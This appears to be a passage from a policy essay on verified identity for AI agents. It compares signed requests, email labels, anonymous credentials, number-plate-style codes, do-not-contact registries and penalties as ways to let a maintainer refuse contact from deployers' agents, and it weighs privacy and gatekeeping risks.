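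A person can download a published model and run an agent at home without getting a verified identity for it. If Birch does this, no provider can suspend its agent, and the maintainer sees whatever name the agent gives.

This is a problem mainly for identities that model providers issue. A deployer can sign requests whichever model it uses, and AULA's registry could list an agent that runs on an open model. But Birch has to take part. If it doesn't, only a rule that shuts out unidentified agents can stop it, and whoever enforces the rule still has to tell those agents from people. Requiring people to identify themselves too would solve that, but it would do serious harm to everyone who reads or writes anonymously.

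### Email and telephone calls

Web Bot Auth covers requests to web servers, but the maintainer's complaint began with an email. Suppose Alder's agent writes to her through Gmail, using a browser that signs its requests. Google's server receives the signature but doesn't pass it on, so nothing in the email shows that an agent wrote it.

Gmail could check the agent's signature and add a label to the message. Her provider would need to trust Gmail's labels, and the two would need a common format for them. This seems worth building, since a few companies handle much of the world's email. An agent that runs its own mail server could still leave the label off, but her provider could treat unknown servers with more suspicion, as many providers already do.

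Caller-ID authentication verifies the phone number, but not whether a person or an agent is speaking. A pull request shows the account that opened it, and hosts can block that account. But the maintainer doesn't see any signature the agent used when it connected to the site.

### Privacy and gatekeepers

If every agent carried its user's name, websites could record what each person's agent read, compared or bought. A person looking for a divorce lawyer or a women's shelter has good reason to avoid that. Deployers may also need privacy, for example when journalists use agents to check what a company shows different customers.

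Rescorla and Barnes propose that trusted bodies, called anchors, vet bots and give them anonymous credentials. A website learns that one of an anchor's approved bots is visiting, but not which one. It can still limit how many requests each bot makes. This proposal and the signed version had equal time on the IETF (2026) agenda for July.

The maintainer could use this system to refuse every bot from an anchor, but not to block Alder alone. She couldn't tell whether two visits came from the same bot. An anchor could require its bots to obey a do-not-contact registry, but if one broke the rule, the anchor couldn't tell from the anonymous credential which bot to expel.

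A reasonable compromise would be for each agent to carry a code that works like a car's number plate. The maintainer could recognise the deployer by the code without learning their name, which a registry would hold and disclose only for a valid complaint. People would have to trust the registry, and sites could still use the code to link visits by the same deployer.

Identity checks also give power to whoever runs them. In *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, Nottingham (2026) reports the fear that all bots will eventually have to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to introduce and push some markets towards centralisation. He also records the opposite complaint, that powerful bots already have too much influence over websites.

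Cloudflare helped write the standard, checks signatures for its customers and requires signed agents to follow its policy. A new agent that Cloudflare didn't recognise could lose access to much of the web without any law or court requiring it. Several independent registries with published rules and a right of appeal would be safer. The maintainer should still be able to refuse an agent that every registry has approved.

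### Identity, lists and penalties

Suppose these problems were solved and every email from an agent carried a verified deployer's name. Cedar, a deployer that has never dealt with the maintainer, has its agent email her. She can see that Cedar sent the email, but she has still received it. Whether verified identity makes her refusal stick depends on what else is in place.

| What accompanies Cedar's verified identity | Cedar's first message | Its later messages |
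|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Arrives | Arrive |
| Her own block on Cedar | Arrives | Stop until Cedar gets a new identity |
| A do-not-contact registry with no penalty | Stops if Cedar chooses to check | Same |
| A registry with a penalty for ignoring it | Stops if Cedar expects the penalty to cost more than it gains | Same |
| A mail provider that rejects all agents for her | Stops | Stop |

A registry lets her refuse before the first message, and verified agent identity lets a regulator find deployers who don't check it. Without the registry, Cedar could argue that it had no way to know she had refused.

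The mail provider's block works without a registry or Cedar's name, but it depends on a reliable label, which Cedar has a strong incentive to remove. A regulator therefore has to penalise deployers who hide their agents, which requires tracing some of the unlabelled messages.

Verified identity alone therefore wouldn't bind Cedar. It could stop all four repeat contacts from deployers that have something to lose if it were combined with a registry and a penalty, or with a block at the point of delivery. Someone running an open model under a false name would still get through wherever the recipient's provider or website couldn't recognise the agent.
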